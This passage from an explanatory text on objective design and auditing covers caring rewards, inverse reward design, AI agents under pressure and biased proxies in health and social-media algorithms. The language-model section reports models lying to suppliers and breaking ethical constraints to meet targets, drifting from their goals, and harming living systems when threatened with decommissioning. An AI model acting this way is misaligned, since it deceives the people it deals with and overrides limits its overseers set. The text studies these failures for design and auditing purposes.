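AUP and relative reachability measure what the software itself could still do, which may differ from what other people can do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the reward directly. When the software finishes its task in state s, it receives a bonus of

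γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s).

V(s) is the total future reward that someone else could expect from state s, and P(V) is the probability that V describes them correctly. The caring coefficient, α₂, sets how much others count, and α₁ sets how much the software's own reward counts.

In one gridworld experiment, two agents each had to fetch wood, a hammer and a key to make a box. There was only one key, so the second agent could not finish unless the first returned it. Each step carried a one-point penalty. The table shows the results with α₁ = 1.

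| Caring coefficient | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses one point and saves the second 90, so its behaviour changes when the coefficient reaches 1/90, or about 0.011. Any coefficient between 0.011 and 1 gives the same result, which suggests that a designer can prevent some serious harms without knowing the exact weight. A coefficient above 1 only moves a loss of eight points from one agent to the other.

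Setting the coefficient too high can hurt third parties. In another example, the first agent cared ten times as much about a neighbour's garden as about itself. It gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Alamdari and colleagues describe versions of the objective that consider only the worst-off agent or give no credit for making anyone better off. The designer therefore faces the same choice as with any social welfare function.

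They tested the method only in gridworlds, where the other agents follow fixed habits. They acknowledge that they have no way to find out real people's prospects, and that people's rewards may not be on the same scale. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids the need for that information by having the software assume that others share some of its rewards. This would work poorly for someone whose needs differ from the software's, such as a patient on home dialysis.

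### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer wrote the objective with particular conditions in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the software ask which true objectives would make the stated one a sensible choice for those conditions. If w is a possible set of true weights, then

P(w given the stated objective) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w).

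Here φ describes the behaviour the stated objective produces in the test conditions, β measures how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated objectives would have done.

In their main example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. No route in the tests crossed lava, so the entry for lava in φ is zero and the formula gives the same result whatever weight lava has. The robot learns that the objective contains no information about lava, not that lava is harmless.

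The same reasoning would help the parcel company if it had tested its planner only by day. The stated objective gives lost sleep no value, but nobody was asleep during the tests. If the planner assigns equal probability to harms of €0 and €30 a trip, the expected harm is €15 and a €10 detour is worth taking.

In gridworld tests, a robot that took the objective literally drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and was cautious about uncertain outcomes went around it. The cautious robot also did better when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, and headed for the target that both identified. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several objectives, each written for its own environment. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that, when uncertain about a situation, also ask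 the user about it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the stated objective is correct in the conditions for which the designer wrote it. This is a serious limitation for non-market welfare, because a price-based objective usually omits the same things in testing as in use. If the company had tested its planner at night and ignored the residents, the software would treat the omission as evidence that their sleep did not matter.

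### Two remedies with proofs

The experiments cover only particular simulations, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more general results about the incomplete objectives that, in their model, drive omitted attributes to their minimum. One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level and have the objective measure the true value of the others, so that any rise in the objective is also a rise in utility.

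This prevents harm but may also prevent any improvement. In the recommender system, holding diversity and well-being at their starting level of 7 uses 98 of the resource limit of 100. Revenue and engagement, at 1 each, already make the best use of the remaining 2. Utility therefore stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

The other remedy is to update the objective often, so that it always contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender system, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. All four are then equally sensitive, and someone has to stop the optimiser.

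The proof relies on a speed limit that keeps the optimiser from moving far between reviews. Suppose revenue and engagement have reached 4, diversity and well-being have fallen to about 5.8, and utility is 19.7. If the optimiser can move at most 0.1 units a day, it can move about 3 units in a month, and utility will still be higher than at the last review. In two months it could move 6 units and lower utility to 18.3.

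The optimiser must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the objective. If it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. The person in charge must know which attributes matter most and be free to revise the objective or stop the system, so the proof does not cover an optimiser that can resist correction.

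Combining both remedies can reach the best possible state if extra units of each attribute become less valuable or take more resources to produce, in the way the model assumes. At each review, the objective contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the others stay fixed. In the example, the designers could first optimise revenue and diversity, which moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each and raises utility to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being then raises it to 20. But the designers would have to meet the assumptions of both remedies, and holding well-being fixed is hard if nobody can measure it.

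### Written instructions for language models

Language-model agents usually get their objectives in ordinary words, so a designer can write "maximise profit, but pay valid refunds". Such instructions can cover cases that no formula anticipates, but the model may not treat them as limits. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation will trade away values that people meant as firm constraints. This seems too strong a claim about all optimisers, since a lexicographic algorithm can be built not to make such trades, but it is more plausible for constraints written in a prompt.

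In the BioBlue tests, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) asked language models to run simple simulations for many steps. The tasks included keeping a quantity near a target, harvesting a shared resource without exhausting it, and balancing two goals. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to maximise one quantity without limit, and they rarely recovered. The models were small by today's standards and the tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that a short test can miss this kind of failure.

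Results were more encouraging in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), in which Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), though every model drifted to some extent.

Performance targets put more direct pressure on instructions. In another 2025 benchmark, Miles Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint could help to meet a target. The rate at which models broke constraints ranged from about 1% to 71%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. This range suggests that training can make a large difference. Results from Vending-Bench suggest something similar. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles that include honesty, yet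 several of them lied to suppliers when told to maximise a bank balance, while Opus 4.8 did not.

*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises the same concern about nature. It says that models generally protect life in obvious dilemmas but may destroy living systems when given a quota, threatened with decommissioning or told to pursue a single metric. Further training might help. In *Bioalignment* (2026), a small amount of further training made two small models more favourable to biological solutions to technical problems, without making them less capable. The experiment measured the models' answers to 50 prompts, so it does not show whether the change would last under a quota.

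The evidence supports using written principles for decisions that need judgement, but not relying on them alone for limits that must hold. A payment system can refund valid claims automatically, and a water utility's software can reject any plan that takes a household below its floor. The agent should not have permission to change these checks.

### Choosing a method

These methods work best together. The parcel company could give noise a money value, ban lorries from the district after midnight, and review the planner's objective every few months.

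| Situation | Method | What the designer must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in attributes with known values | weighted sum | exchange rates | picks extremes over balanced plans |
| Several attributes, none of which should get very low | concave function | a curve and a zero point | good averages hide bad years |
| A known minimum | constraint with a learned price | the minimum level | holds only on average |
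| One aim outranks the others, but nobody knows what level is possible | lexicographic learning | a ranking and a tolerance | the first aim takes everything |
| Damage that nobody can list beforehand | side-effect penalty | a baseline and a penalty strength | blocks useful changes |
| Other people depend on what the optimiser leaves behind | reward that includes their prospects | estimates of their prospects, and weights | wrong estimates of what they need |
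| Conditions differ from those in testing | inverse reward design | a description of the test conditions | repeats omissions made in testing |
| Changes are slow and people can step in | frequent updates to the objective | current priorities and a speed limit | harm occurs between reviews |
| A language model does varied work | written principles, with firm limits in code | principles, limits and restricted permissions | drifts or breaks rules under pressure |

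## Testing whether the objective serves the people it is meant for

Even carefully chosen weights and minimum levels can produce an objective that fails the people it was meant to help. A high score does not rule this out, because an optimiser that pursues the wrong thing well also scores highly. Someone has to audit the optimiser by comparing its decisions with evidence from outside the objective. An audit has six steps: state what the objective is for, find an independent measure of that purpose, compare groups of people with the same score, try a different proxy, track the attributes the objective omits, and repeat these steps after deployment.

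The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be.

### State what the objective is for

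The algorithm helped select patients for care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

A statement of purpose should name what people want, not the number in the objective. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the target (what a system claims to predict), the proxy, and the label (the recorded value a model learns from). Here the target was need for care, the proxy was cost, and the label was each patient's total medical spending in a year.

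Two assumptions connect the label to the purpose. The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The developer assumed that the patients with the greatest need would cost the most. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost is a good guide to need, but not whether need is a good guide to benefit. Need can also be a poor guide, just as the poorest household is not always the one that gains most from a cash grant.

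Choosing cost made some sense, since health systems ran the programmes partly to save money, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar algorithms. An auditor who accepted saving money as the programmes' whole purpose might have found nothing wrong.

### Find an independent measure

The measure used to check a proxy should not share the proxy's errors. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They linked the scores to medical records, counted each patient's active chronic conditions, and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

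These measures are only partly independent of cost. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has smaller bills and fewer recorded diagnoses. This makes people with poor access to care look healthier than they are, so the real health gap between the groups was probably larger than the measured one.

### Compare people with the same score

If a score reflects need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

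E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where H is the measure of illness, R is the score and E is the average. The hospital's data failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 18% of those in the programme because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2 for White patients. A score that tracked illness properly would have selected even more of them, but an auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

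Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would be selected without the bias. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, information no algorithm has in advance, so the 46.5% shows the size of the bias and is not a forecast of the share a better algorithm would select.

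### Why accurate cost prediction hid the fault

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Checking the predictions against actual costs would therefore have shown little sign of bias.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way some doctors treat Black patients.

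Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition when a patient has good access to care, but only $1,500 when access is poor. A perfect cost predictor gives the same score, $6,000, to a patient with good access and three conditions and to a patient with poor access and four. Predicting cost more accurately cannot fix this, because the predictions are already exact.

Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that predicts costs much better than an established model for people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The new model puts 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the established one. For Hispanic beneficiaries, the figures are 22.9% and 12.2%. The new predictions closely match what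 these groups actually cost, so they are better for forecasting spending, but they would mislead anyone who used them to decide who needs care.

### Swap the proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. The middle columns show this group's share of all patients' costs and conditions. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

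| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured almost as much avoidable cost (18.2% compared with 18.7%), so a health system that hoped to save money by preventing emergencies would have lost very little by switching.

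The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but they did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

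### When more data make decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs to a model can make it worse at predicting the outcome of interest when the label it is trained on is biased. Developers often include every input they have, assuming the model will ignore any that are useless. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer offences. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will rate that person as the higher risk because they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

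They also prove a general condition. Let Y be what the designer cares about, Y′ the proxy, X the existing inputs and Z a possible extra input. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y if, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

where Cov(Y, Z | X) describes whether Y and Z rise together among people with the same X. The same holds if Z says nothing about Y once X is known. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes in a straight line with Z. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra data help as usual.

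Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models for predicting patients' costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. This is probably because past spending partly reflects how easily someone can get care, which helps more in predicting bills than in predicting illness.

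A designer needs some data on Y to check the condition. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, which may be too few to train a model but enough to choose its inputs. Their result does not mean that models should always ignore race. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, one input, family history, was under-reported more for Black participants, so a model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Including race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

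Small samples may also be enough to detect a biased label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many records an autoencoder needs to learn the patterns in each group. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. If it needs very different numbers of records for high-risk Black and White patients, the label is probably picking out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

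A sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data, showed a clear difference when the label was total cost, with one group needing nearly 40% more records than the other. It showed no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions. The method therefore detected a bias that earlier research had needed far more data to establish. But it tests only whether the selected patients are similar across groups, so a label that overlooked depression equally in both groups would pass.

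### Track what the objective leaves out

An auditor should record attributes that the objective omits, starting with those that compete with the objective for money, time or attention. In Vending-Bench, for example, an auditor would count unpaid refunds as well as the bank balance. In the hospital data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits, which may be a sign of poor access to care that total cost does not show.

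Social media ranking is a useful second case because the people affected can say what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X), whose algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering.

The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The table shows how ratings of the algorithm's choices differed from ratings of the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

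| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But users barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets.

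Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy, users' stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten the user most wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but largely because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that ranked by stated preference might therefore show people more of what they already agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and this side effect disappeared.

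The new ranking had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results. The effects on readers may also be short-lived. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on how people felt about the opposing side. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users say they hold.

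### Repeat the audit after deployment

An objective that passes an audit before launch can fail later because the population changes, people record data differently, or a stronger optimiser finds harmful options that a weaker one missed. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test that compared patients with sepsis to patients without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions had become less reliable, and nobody had noticed in routine use.

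After launch, the optimiser affects the outcomes that an auditor measures. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 patients for extra care. Without it, they would have 40 emergency admissions between them, and the care prevents 15. An auditor who sees only the remaining 25 might conclude that the algorithm overestimated these patients' needs. Before using their health measures, Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the programme had little effect on them.

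A comparison group can solve this problem. If a programme has too few places, its managers can hold a lottery among patients with similar scores and compare those who get a place with those who don't. This would also test the assumption, which the original audit left untested, that the patients with the greatest need benefit most.

### When the new measure becomes a target

Once a designer has replaced cost with the number of chronic conditions, that number becomes a target. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which the table applies to recorded chronic conditions.

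| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | choosing the highest scores also selects measurement errors | some top-ranked patients have mistaken diagnoses | scores fall when someone measures them again |
| Extremal | the measure and the purpose diverge at extreme values | the patients with the most conditions are too ill for the programme to help | benefits level off or fall among the highest scores |
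| Causal | changing the measure does not change what it stands for | an optimiser told to reduce recorded conditions cuts testing | recorded conditions fall but deaths and emergencies do not |
| Adversarial | people with other aims manipulate the measure | clinics add doubtful diagnoses to win places for their patients | diagnoses jump when they start to count, or cluster just above the cutoff |

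The regressional form happens even if everyone is honest. Suppose a score equals need plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected need above average = score above average × V(need) / (V(need) + V(error)),

where V is the variance. If need and error vary equally, a patient who scores 4 points above average is likely to be only 2 points above average in need. The ranking is still the best available as long as the errors are similar for everyone, so this form usually leads to disappointing results more than to harmful choices.

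The adversarial form can be expensive. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that these insurers' patients had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses may be correct, so an auditor should check whether these patients also have worse test results or higher death rates.

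Stated preferences can also be manipulated. If a platform ranked each post by whether users said they wanted more like it, popular accounts could ask their followers to say yes.

The best protection is to keep at least one good measure out of the objective and not tie anyone's pay to it. In the hospital study, chronic conditions revealed the bias and then became one of the new labels. Once a model is trained to predict them, they are no longer an independent check on it. The next auditor would need something else, such as blood tests or death rates.

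### What an audit cannot find

Comparing groups reveals differences only between the groups someone chose to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients, which could not show whether, for example, Black women fared worse than Black men. A comparison also cannot show whether the purpose was right. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate and meet formal standards of fairness while pursuing the wrong target.

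The most serious gap in these tests is that they miss harm to people who are not in the data. Every patient in the hospital study had insurance and a primary care doctor. Someone with neither had no score, so correcting the label could not help them. Milli and colleagues surveyed people who used Twitter at least a few times a week, which excluded anyone who had left because of the hostility.

An auditor can at least calculate how much people missing from the data could change an estimate of need. Suppose 18% of the people in a district's health records have a serious unmet need, but the records leave out 10% of residents. If none of the missing residents has such a need, the true rate is 0.9 × 18% = 16.2%. If all of them do, it is 26.2%. More data on the people in the records cannot narrow that range. Comparing the records with a census can show roughly how many people are missing and where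 they live, but someone has to ask them what they need.
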